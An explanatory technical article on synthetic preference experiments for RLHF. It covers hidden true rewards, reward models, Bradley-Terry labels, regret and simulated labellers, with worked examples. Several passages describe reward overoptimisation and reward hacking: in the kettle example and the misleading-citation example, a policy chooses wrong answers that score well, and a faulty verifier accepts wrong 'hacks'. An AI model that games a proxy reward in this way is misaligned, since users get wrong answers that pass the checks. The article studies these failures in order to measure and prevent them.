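# Checking reward models and RLHF policies against a hidden true reward in synthetic preference experiments

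## What a hidden reward makes it possible to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it, mostly on language models, when they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. RLHF assumes that people's judgements reflect a true reward, a number for how good each output really is. Nobody can observe that number, so nobody can check directly whether training has raised it.

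In a synthetic preference experiment, the experimenter avoids this problem by choosing the reward function. The experimenter uses it to produce the judgements that people would otherwise supply, hides it from the learning system, and then uses it to grade what the system learned.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each context. For a chatbot, the context is the prompt and the response is the whole reply. Developers start from a *reference policy* that already answers fairly well and improve it in three steps.

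1. They collect comparisons. Labellers see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. They fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is a function that gives each context-response pair a score, with preferred responses scoring higher as far as the fit allows.
3. They train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way, though they count the steps differently. They start with supervised training on human-written demonstrations, and they treat collecting comparisons and training the reward model as one step. A team of 40 contractors supplied the labels. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Policy training then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored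 the policy's outputs instead. When a policy is trained to increase this score, the score is called the *proxy reward*.

Inferring scores from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, usually the *Bradley-Terry model*. Under this model, response y beats response y' with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where x is the context, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win, while a response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as the *Reward Model Training Demo*, an interactive teaching page, points out.

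Developers also have to decide how far to let the policy move. *KL divergence* measures, in nats, how far a trained policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and is zero when they haven't changed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted a multiple of it from the proxy reward, partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. *Best-of-n sampling* needs no policy training. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

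*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy's decision in two ways. In the first, a language model makes a long series of decisions, one for each token (a word or part of one). The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only at the end. In the second, the policy makes a single decision. It receives a context, picks one response, and gets a reward. This one-step problem is called a *contextual bandit*, and most synthetic experiments treat RLHF this way.

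Treating text generation as a bandit problem loses little, because the next state is always the old text with the new token attached. But a bandit has only one reward for the whole response, while a reward model in robot control can spread credit over the individual steps that led to a good result. In return, if the contexts and responses are few enough to list, an experimenter can compute a policy's average reward by summing over a table, with no sampling error.

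### What human labels leave open

With real people, the obvious test of a reward model is to measure its *accuracy on labels* on held-out comparisons. This is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the recorded, possibly noisy, preference. How informative it is depends on the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time and with the researchers about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers to 77%. If a reward model matched 72% of such labels, its accuracy alone would not show whether it had captured everything that matters about a summary and missed only the noise, or had learned the labellers' habits.

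Ziegler and colleagues ran into a likely case of this. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. More labels from the same people would reflect the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who trained it, since success shows only that the model fits their judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues more generally that human approval serves as both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so failures in one will tend to coincide with failures in the other.

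The alternative is to train a policy on the reward model and examine how it behaves. This is closer to what developers care about, but it doesn't separate faults in the reward model from faults in the policy training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a sound reward model can score badly because the optimiser fails to find the behaviour it rewards, while a faulty one can score well if its faults don't matter in the test environment. The result also depends on the algorithm, network design and amount of compute.

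A good policy is weak evidence that the reward model trained alongside it is good. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports that learned rewards could fail when used to train a new policy from scratch, a problem that checking only the original policy could have missed. This happened in both small tabular worlds and continuous control tasks. How badly the rewards failed depended on the design of the reward model and on the mix of behaviour in its training data.

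### The synthetic loop

A synthetic experiment keeps the pipeline and replaces the people. In order, the experimenter:

1. chooses a *hidden reward* r*(x, y), which gives every response in every context its true worth;
2. samples contexts, and a pair of responses for each;
3. labels each pair by consulting r*, with or without simulated error;
4. withholds r* from the learner, which receives only the contexts, responses and labels;
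5. fits a reward model to the labels;
6. optimises a policy against the reward model;
7. brings r* back and grades both the reward model and the policy with it.

Even when the reward is hidden, the environment can reveal part of the goal to the learner. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed this in some simulated robot tasks where the episode ends when the robot falls over. They replaced these early endings with a penalty in the reward, so the learner had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad.

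An example with one prompt shows what the grading involves. Someone asks how to descale a kettle, and three replies are possible.

| Reply | Hidden reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | 2 | 1.5 |
| B: correct but padded | 1 | 0.2 |
| C: fluent but wrong | 0 | 0.6 |

The reward model's *accuracy on the hidden reward* is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as r*. It correctly ranks A above B and C but wrongly ranks C above B, so its accuracy is two thirds.

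A policy's *true value* is its expected hidden reward over contexts and responses. If the reference policy gives each reply a probability of one third, its true value is 1. Training that fully maximizes the proxy reward produces a policy that always gives reply A, with a true value of 2 and a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1 nats, from the reference policy. *Regret* is the true value of a stated comparison policy minus the true value of the policy under test. The trained policy has zero regret against the best possible policy. The *win-rate* is the probability that one policy's response beats another's in the same context, under a stated rule for deciding comparisons. If the reply with the higher hidden reward always wins and ties count half, the trained policy's win-rate against the reference policy is 83%. If Bradley-Terry draws on r* decide each comparison, it is 70%.

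So the policy earns the highest possible true reward even though the reward model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The example follows a case from Gleave and colleagues in which an agent learns the order A, C, B when the user's order is A, B, C, and A then becomes unavailable. If A is also removed from the kettle question and the reference policy now splits evenly between B and C, its average proxy reward is 0.4 and its average true reward is 0.5. Training moves the policy to C, which raises the proxy reward to 0.6 and lowers the true reward to 0, for a regret of 1 against a policy that always gives B. This is a small example of *overoptimisation*, in which further gains in proxy reward are accompanied by a fall in true reward.

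Experimenters who can measure both the true reward and the proxy reward can also tell where a failure came from. If a policy's true reward is low and its proxy reward is well below the highest attainable, the optimiser failed to maximise the proxy. If the true reward is low even though the proxy reward is close to its maximum, the reward model is at fault. Human labels alone don't allow this diagnosis, because only the proxy reward is then available.

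*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects to this whole design because reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can specify the true reward, so comparison with a known one reveals little about the accuracy of learned rewards in the real world. This seems right about any particular reward model fitted to people. But a synthetic experiment tests a procedure, which includes the amount of data, the fitting method and the optimiser. If a procedure fails with a simple reward and honest labels, there is no obvious reason to trust it when the reward is more complex and the labels are less honest.

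### Where the design came from

Simulated answers to preference questions are older than the term RLHF. Christiano and colleagues report that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) ran experiments with "synthetic" human feedback, drawn from the same statistical model that the learner used. Christiano's group applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, using eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a reward. The learner never received that reward. It sent pairs of short clips to either a human contractor or a synthetic oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers then scored the trained agents on the true reward.

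With 700 labels the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. On Atari, which was harder, 3,300 synthetic labels came close to matching training on the real score in Pong and BeamRider, but synthetic labels never caught up in Breakout and Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues could also compare people with the oracle, because both answered the same kind of question. On the robotics tasks, human labels typically ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, and they did better on one task, a four-legged walker. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), examined how well the reward model fitted and how noisy labels affected training.

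The bandit half of the design comes from a separate line of research on *dueling bandits*, in which a learner tries two actions and finds out only which one won. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it back to Yue and Joachims (2009) and describe how later theorists adapted its algorithms to problems with many steps. For language models, treating a whole response as one action turns the many-step problem back into a single-step one, a contextual dueling bandit.

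In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought the design to language models with a "mock sentiment" task. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews, used its log-odds that a text was positive as the true reward, and had a simulated labeller always pick the continuation with the highest reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated queries, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward. Because they knew the true reward, they could also calculate the best policy available at each KL divergence and see how far short their own fell. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the approach a subject of study in its own right in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human labellers throughout.

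### Three things called ground truth

Papers in this field use "ground truth" for rewards of quite different origin, and the difference affects what a good grade is worth.

The hidden reward, r*, is often an invented formula. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a linear contextual bandit in which each context is a pair of numbers and there are 50 possible responses. A fixed, randomly generated neural network turns each context-response pair into ten features, and r* is the sum of those features with random weights. Every pair has an exact reward, so the only uncertainty in the grading comes from what the experimenter chooses to sample. The risk is that the invented setup matches the learner's model too closely. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025), whose learner observes rewards rather than preferences, guards against this by defining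 the true reward with slightly richer features than the learner has, so that no fitted model can be exactly right.

A *gold reward model* is a trained reward model that serves as the hidden reward in language-model experiments. It can score real prose, which no short formula does convincingly, but it also makes errors, and these count as correct in the experiment. In the mock sentiment study, the review classifier worked well as a hidden reward for testing the method but was a rather poor substitute for what people meant by positive text. Human judges preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the classifier 77% of the time.

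The remaining candidate is a checkable answer, such as a correct sum, whose truth does not depend on a formula for taste or on another model's opinion. Developers already train language models on such tasks, in a stage that Lambert separates from RLHF and calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The automatic checker can still be wrong, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models such errors with a contextual bandit. The experimenters know whether each response is correct, and they set in advance what share of responses the checker accepts and what share of the accepted ones are "hacks", which are wrong but accepted anyway. If the checker accepts half of all responses and a fifth of those are hacks, then 40% of responses are correct and accepted, 10% are hacks, and the other 50% are rejected. Correctness is then the hidden reward and the checker's verdict is the proxy. However,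 correctness cannot supply a preference between two correct answers, which is most of what human labellers are there to provide.

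## Building the world: contexts, responses and the hidden reward

An experimenter has to choose which contexts appear and how often, which responses are possible, what form the hidden reward r* takes, how the reference policy behaves, and which policy supplies the pairs for comparison. These choices determine what the experimenter can measure later, and they can determine which learning method performs best.

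The kettle question, with a fourth reply added, is a world small enough to check by hand. It has one context and a reference policy that gives each reply a probability of 1/4.

| Reply | Correct? | Short? | Hidden reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | yes | no | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | no | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | no | no | −1 | 0.25 |

The reference policy's true value is (2 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and a policy that always gives A has a true value of 2. The rewards also follow a formula that starts at −1, adds 2 if the reply is correct, and adds 1 if it is short. The formula matters when a learner has to work from features of the replies and cannot keep a separate score for each one.

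### Contexts

With many contexts, the true value is an average of averages:

V(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) Σᵧ π(y|x) r*(x, y),

where ρ(x) is the probability that context x arrives and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y there. Suppose a second context makes up a quarter of the traffic and reverses the rewards, so that A is worth −1 and D is worth 2. A policy that always gives A now has a true value of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. A policy that gives A in the first context and D in the second still earns 2. With only one context, the experimenter could not tell these two policies apart.

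With a finite set of contexts, experimenters can compute a policy's value exactly, without sampling. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* describes each context by seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 contexts, and allows 32 actions in each, so all 4,096 expected rewards can be listed. If contexts come from a continuous distribution, the sum over responses can still be exact for each context, but the average over contexts must be estimated from a sample. Testing every policy on the same sampled contexts removes much of the noise from comparisons between policies.

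The experimenter must also decide how much the reward depends on the context alone. In online advertising, according to the same paper, the chance of a click can vary by two orders of magnitude with the page and the user, but by less than a factor of two between a good and an average recommendation. The paper's synthetic world has the same imbalance, which makes learning from raw rewards hard because most of the variation in reward has nothing to do with the action.

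If the hidden reward for response y in context x is r*(x, y) = c(x) + a(x, y), both responses in a pair share the same c(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Preference labels therefore carry no information about c(x), so an experimenter should compare a reward model's scores only within a context. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* removes the ambiguity by requiring scores to average zero under a fixed distribution of contexts and responses.

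### Responses

With a short list of responses, the experimenter can compute exactly each policy's true value, the best response in each context, and the best policy for any given KL penalty. To find that best policy, the experimenter multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r*/β), where r* is the true reward and β is the weight on the penalty, then divides by the sum over every response so that the probabilities add up to one.

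Possible text replies quickly become too numerous to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token replies. The experimenter then has to sample replies, which still estimates averages fairly well. In the four-reply world, the hidden reward has a standard deviation of about 1.12 under the reference policy, so 100 sampled replies estimate its mean with a standard error of 0.11, and 10,000 with a standard error of 0.011.

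Maxima are harder to estimate from a sample, because the best reply in the sample may be worse than the best reply that exists. Regret measured against the sample's best reply can therefore be too small. A reply that the reference policy gives once in 100,000 draws will be missing from about 90% of samples of 10,000, yet a trained policy may end up giving it every time.

### The form of the hidden reward

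The simplest r* is a table with an independent entry for each response. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* includes a world of this kind, with one context and ten responses whose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Nothing about one response predicts the reward of another, so the learner needs comparisons that involve every response.

A linear reward, r*(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), θ*⟩, is a weighted sum of features φ with hidden weights θ*. Because all responses are scored with the same weights, each comparison also provides information about responses the labeller never saw. A neural network or other nonlinear function can make the reward depend on interactions between features, which makes it closer to human taste but harder to learn.

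The scale of r* matters as well as its shape, because under the Bradley-Terry model the size of the reward differences determines how often a label agrees with r*. In the ten-response world no difference exceeds 1, so labels prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time. Doubling every reward would keep the ranking the same but raise that maximum to 88%. Two worlds with different reward formulas may therefore also differ in label noise, and an experimenter who wants to study only the shape should match their scales.

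### The reference policy and the training pairs

The uniform reference policy in the four-reply world makes the experiment easier, because every reply turns up often. The ten-response world is nearly as easy in this respect. Its reference policy applies a softmax (exponentiate, then rescale to probabilities) to random numbers between 0 and 1, so no response is more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. A language model's reference policy, by contrast, may almost never produce the best reply.

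*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a two-response example in which online *direct preference optimization* (DPO) can fail to find the better response. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the online version keeps drawing new pairs from the current policy. The better response is worth 1 and the other is worth 1/2, but the reference policy gives the better one with probability exp(−c/β), for some constant c. Taking c = 1 and β = 0.1 for illustration, that probability is about 0.000045, and 1,000 pairs will miss the better response about 91% of the time. Until the better response appears, online DPO can stay at the reference policy and keep drawing pairs that are likely to miss it.

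The policy that supplies the pairs need not be the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) defines them separately: one or two policies generate the data, while the reference policy is the one training should stay close to. Offline data typically come from a fixed policy, and online data from the one being trained. In practice, one policy often fills both roles. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine for language models, in which the initial model generates several replies to a prompt and labellers receive two of them, picked at random.

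The choice of pairs limits what any learner can find out, however many labels it gets. If the training pairs in the four-reply world are only A against B and C against D, a learner that scores each reply separately can learn that A beats B by one point and C beats D by one point, but not how A compares with C. Scores of 2, 1, 5 and 4 fit the labels exactly as well as the true 2, 1, 0 and −1. A policy that maximises the first set of scores always gives C, whose true reward is 0, less than the reference policy earns.

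Features don't help the learner here. A and B differ only in length, as do C and D, so the labels carry no information about the value of correctness. Pairing B with D and C with D works much better. The B–D comparisons isolate correctness and the C–D comparisons isolate brevity, so a linear learner can add the two effects and conclude that A is best, although A never appeared in training.

Scheid and colleagues express this with a *design matrix*. For each pair, take the difference d between the two feature vectors, form the matrix d dᵀ, and add these up over all pairs. With the features in the order (correct, short), one A–B pair and one C–D pair give

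[0 0; 0 2],

where the semicolon separates rows. The zero in the top left corner means that no pair varied correctness alone or together with length. One B–D pair and one C–D pair give

[1 0; 0 1],

which covers both features. It also follows that two excellent replies with nearly identical features teach a labeller's employer very little. Scheid and colleagues use the matrix to choose the most informative pairs before anyone labels them. For a linear reward with d features and T labelled pairs, they prove that the resulting worst-case regret falls roughly as d/√T, and that no method can do better in the worst case except by constants and logarithmic factors.

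The offline guarantee in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* depends on coverage in the same way. Its regret bound grows when the best policy's average features point in a direction along which the training pairs rarely vary.

### Two published worlds

The linear world in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* has 50 responses and ten features generated by a fixed network. Each context contains two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network takes the context joined to a vector that identifies the response, and the outputs of its tanh hidden layer are the features. The hidden reward's ten weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The policies are softmax functions of weighted sums of the same ten features. The reference policy belongs to this family and also supplies the offline pairs.

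The experiment compared two ways of estimating the reward. The baseline was maximum likelihood, the ordinary fit to the labels. The new method, VPO, adjusts that fit according to how much value the best policy for each candidate reward function would achieve. When the learner can collect new comparisons, VPO favours candidates for which this value is high, which encourages exploration. When the data are fixed, it favours candidates for which the value is low, which guards against trusting an estimate that is high only by chance.

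Averaged over 50 runs, online VPO with a suitable setting did slightly worse than the baseline over the first 100 iterations but accumulated less regret in the long run. Offline, both methods improved with more data, and VPO stayed closer to the optimum. These results held in both the linear world and the ten-response table.

The experimenters calculated the regret in these plots from each policy's hidden reward minus β times the KL divergence. They set β = 5 for the online linear problem and β = 1 elsewhere to make the differences between methods easier to see. In the four-reply world, the policy that is best under such a penalty has a true value of 1.49 when β = 1 and only 0.75 when β = 5. An experiment with a large β therefore compares each method with a policy that may itself earn far less hidden reward than the best response would.

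*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) enlarged the same world to 500 responses and 100 weights. Its method starts with 500 offline pairs from the reference policy and then collects more online. The method's regret grew much more slowly than that of the purely online methods, even after the experimenters counted the 500 offline pairs towards its total. They gave the competing VPO methods the best of several settings. The result suggests that offline data still helps when there are many more responses to explore, at least where the features are known and the reward is linear in them.

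Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped linearity. Each context offers ten responses, and each response has 20 features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With x now standing for a response's feature vector and θ for a vector of hidden weights, they used three rewards:

- square: 10(xᵀθ)²
- sine: 2 sin(xᵀθ)
- cosine: cos(3xᵀθ)

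A Bradley-Terry model generated the preference labels, and the learner was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The method, Neural-ADB, also chooses which contexts and responses to compare. It compares the response that currently looks best with one that is promising but uncertain. Each experiment was run ten times.

The Neural-ADB experiments measured the gap in reward between the best response and the chosen one, both on average and in the worst context. The version of Neural-ADB that adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimates had the smallest average gap on all three rewards (square, sine and cosine). In the worst context, it beat the other methods on the square and sine rewards, but not clearly on the cosine.

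Several of the competing methods assumed a linear reward, but in two of the three worlds a linear model's accuracy on the hidden reward is exactly 50%, whatever weights it learns. The square and cosine rewards in those worlds stay the same when every feature of a response flips sign, while a linear score reverses. For every pair that a linear model ranks correctly, there is therefore an equally likely mirror-image pair that it ranks wrongly. Beating such a model is weak evidence that Neural-ADB chooses its comparisons well. The neural versions of earlier methods, which Verma and colleagues also included, are a fairer comparison because they could learn the curved rewards too.

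### Realisability

A world is *realisable* for a learner if some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the hidden reward r* exactly, apart from a shift in each context. Otherwise the learner is *misspecified*. The linear world above is realisable because the learner uses the same ten features that generate r*. The best policy under the KL penalty is also realisable, because multiplying the reference policy, a softmax of a weighted sum, by exp(r*/β) gives another softmax with weights θ_ref + θ*/β, where θ_ref holds the reference policy's weights.

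Realisable worlds are suitable for testing a theorem that assumes realisability, but they make the method look better than it is. If the pairs cover the features and the optimiser works, the only remaining error comes from having too few labels and shrinks towards zero as labels are added, whereas a misspecified learner keeps some error however many labels it gets. With human preferences, nobody can guarantee that the model class contains the true reward, and there are practical reasons to doubt it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point to InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used in place of people's judgements to train a policy with 175 billion.

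Their analysis shows that the choice of world can determine whether DPO performs better than the two-stage method of training a reward model and then a policy. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and score policies by hidden reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains r* | Reward class lacks r* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both methods find the best policy | DPO finds it; the two-stage route can fall short |
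| Policy class lacks the best policy | The two-stage route finds the best policy in the class; DPO can fall short | Either can win |

An experimenter could make DPO look better by giving the reward model too few features, or make the two-stage route look better by restricting the policy, without changing either algorithm.

Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the hidden reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. The two-stage route beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weakened. It lost when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was. These results match the table, but they come from only three random seeds, and the perfect reward model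 was the hidden reward itself, so the two-stage route did not have to learn it.

Even a fully realisable world can favour reward modelling over DPO. For a simple task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues show that if only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model built to exploit this sparsity can reach an error of order (k log d)/n from n comparisons. DPO's error is of order d/n, because the policy has to represent a mixture of the reward and the reference policy, and the mixture involves all the features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, the errors are about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO. If an experimenter draws every reward weight at random from a continuous distribution, the reward will not have this sparsity.

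### Breaking the match by degrees

A good design starts with a realisable world and then introduces flaws in steps, so that any drop in performance has a known cause. The four-reply world allows three kinds of flaw. In each case below, a linear learner gets unlimited labels, spread evenly over all six pairs, and a policy then maximises the learned score, splitting probability evenly among tied replies.

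| Change | What the learned scores do | Policy's true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rank all four replies correctly | 2 |
| Hide correctness from the learner | Tie A with C | 1 |
| Add a misleading feature | Tie A with C | 1 |
| Add the misleading feature and hide correctness | Put C first | 0 |
| Take 2 extra points from wrong replies that are short | Tie A with B | 1.5 |

When correctness is hidden, the learner can use only length. Short replies win about 67% of the comparisons in which length differs, so the learner gives brevity a weight of 0.71, although its true weight is 1. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't move it toward 1. The learner also cannot distinguish A from C.

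The misleading feature could be a citation that appears in every correct reply and no wrong reply in the training pairs, with the pattern reversed after training. The training data cannot show whether labellers liked the correctness or the citation. A learner with the usual penalty on large weights gives each half the credit, so in the new conditions a correct reply without a citation ties with a wrong reply that has one. If correctness is also hidden from the learner, it gives all the credit to the citation and the policy chooses a wrong answer. Held-out pairs from the original source would not expose the mistake, because the original pattern still holds there and a score based on citations predicts the same labels as one based on correctness. To vary the damage, the experimenter can attach the citation to the correct reply in 100%, 90% or 50% of the training pairs.

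The last change makes r* too complex for the learner's formula to represent. Brevity now raises a correct reply's score by 1 point, but a brief wrong reply gets an extra 2-point deduction, so brevity lowers its score by 1 point overall. A learner that gives brevity a single weight sets it to zero, because the gain for correct replies and the loss for wrong ones cancel. If the extra deduction is 1 point instead of 2, the learned scores are still wrong, but A remains first and the policy loses no true reward. Measuring the policy at several deduction sizes, rather than just one, shows how much misspecification it can tolerate.

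*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* uses observed clicks instead of preferences, and its hidden reward has richer features than its learners. The experimenters collected a first dataset with a uniform policy and fitted a model to it. They then collected a skewed second dataset by choosing the model's top-ranked action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. They trained several methods on the second dataset and scored each resulting policy from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), averaging the scores over 100 random environments.

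| Method | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 500,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward, then pick the best action | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tell the successful action from a resampled one | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Search directly for a good policy | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Predicting the reward stalled at 0.84, while the other two methods kept improving. The middle method resembles a preference comparison because it contrasts two actions in the same context, which cancels the context's effect. Direct search reached 0.96 with the same features as the reward model, so those features could express a much better policy than reward prediction produced. The missing features may explain part of the stall, but the strong context effects could also have caused it. Only a matching run with a realisable reward would separate the two causes.

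## Turning the hidden reward into preference labels

After setting up the synthetic world, the experimenter needs a rule for turning r* into choices between responses. This rule limits how much of r* a learner can recover and caps the expected accuracy of even a perfect reward model on the labels.

### The Bradley-Terry rule and its loss

To label a pair under the Bradley-Terry model, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records y as the winner if the number is below σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y')). In the four-reply world, where A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, B, the worse reply, wins about 27% of its comparisons with A.

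The learner sees only winners and losers. It looks for the reward model r that minimises the *logistic loss*,

L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)),

where wᵢ won comparison i, lᵢ lost it, and n is the number of comparisons. A comparison contributes 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below.

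If every reply has its own score, the loss is lowest when the model predicts as many wins for each reply as the labels record. If the data contain a single pair and A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap in scores is log(73/27), or 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. The learner can recover the size of the gap only because B sometimes wins.

### Deterministic labels, flips, ties and skips

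Many experimenters instead use deterministic labels, where the response with the higher hidden reward always wins. Christiano and colleagues' oracle and Gao and colleagues' labels both worked this way. Other experimenters add random flips or ties to deterministic labels. The table shows the results in the four-reply world with unlimited labels, spread evenly over the six pairs, and a separate score for each reply.

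| Labelling rule | Labels that agree with r* | Fitted gaps A–B, B–C, C–D |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.8% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Better reply always wins | 100% | grow without limit |
| Better reply wins, then 10% of labels flip | 90% | 1.35, 1.19, 1.35 |
| Tie if the gap is below 1.5, otherwise better reply wins | 100% of untied pairs | 0.73, 1.32, 0.73 |

With deterministic labels, widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss a little more, so the final scores depend on how long training runs and on any penalty for large scores. Flips stop the scores from spreading, but the fitted gaps still carry no information about the true ones. If A were worth 100 instead of 2, the labels and the fit would be the same. Flips also affect A against D as often as A against B, while Bradley-Terry upsets fall mostly on close pairs. Combining the two by flipping 10% of Bradley-Terry labels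 lowers the best possible accuracy on labels from 81.8% to 75.4%.

A tie counts as half a win for each reply, so it pulls their scores together and gives the learner some information about how far apart their rewards are. A skip removes the pair from the data. Suppose the labeller skips the comparison between C and D because both are wrong. With Bradley-Terry labels, the learner can still recover the gap between them, because D loses to A and B more often than C does. With deterministic labels, C and D lose every remaining comparison, so the learner cannot tell from the data which is better.

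*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which knowing only the order of the outcomes leads to the wrong decision. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5. Deterministic comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, because the prize beats the safe outcome, which beats the loss.

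Bradley-Terry noise distinguishes the two cases in principle, but the rewards are so large that the lower-reward outcome rarely wins. The safe outcome would beat a prize of 9 about once in 8,000 comparisons and a prize of 11 about once in 60,000.

### Reward scale sets the noise

As in the ten-response world, rescaling r* changes the label noise but not the ranking. The next table shows how a perfect reward model, equal to the rescaled r*, scores on fresh labels from the four-reply world.

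| r* multiplied by | Accuracy on labels | Average loss | Accuracy on the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.2% | 0.689 | 100% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.445 | 100% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.020 | 100% |

The 81.8% is an average over the six pairs. Three pairs differ by one point, two by two points and one by three, so the average is (3 × 0.731 + 2 × 0.881 + 0.953)/6. No reward model can do better on average, because the remaining labels randomly favor the response with the lower true reward. At a scale of 0.1, even a perfect model scores barely better than a coin toss, which has a loss of 0.693.

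The scale also affects how much data the learner needs. At the original scale, about ten comparisons are enough for a majority of labels to favour A over B with 95% probability. At a tenth of that scale, it takes about 1,100.

Some experimenters leave r* unchanged and multiply the reward gap by a *rationality constant* k inside the logistic function. Knox and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as rescaling the reward. A learner that assumes k = 1 when the true value is 5 will therefore recover 5r*. The ranking is correct, but a policy trained on these scores with a KL penalty will move as far from the reference policy as if it were trained on r* with a penalty one-fifth as large.

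### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around labellers with specific flaws. Their teachers compare short clips of a simulated robot, and each teacher except the first departs from perfect labelling in one way:

- Oracle: the clip with the higher total reward always wins.
- Stoc: labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality constant of 1.
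- Mistake: 10% of the oracle's labels flip.
- Skip: the teacher discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward.
- Equal: the teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.
- Myopic: each step counts 10% less than the step after it.

The short-sighted teacher judges a long clip mostly by its end. In the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. A contextual bandit has no equivalent of this flaw unless the experimenter divides a response into parts.

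Because rewards have different scales in different tasks, the thresholds for ties and skips were a tenth of the current agent's average total reward over a clip of the same length. The rationality constant was not adjusted for scale, so the Stoc teacher's error rate probably varied from task to task.

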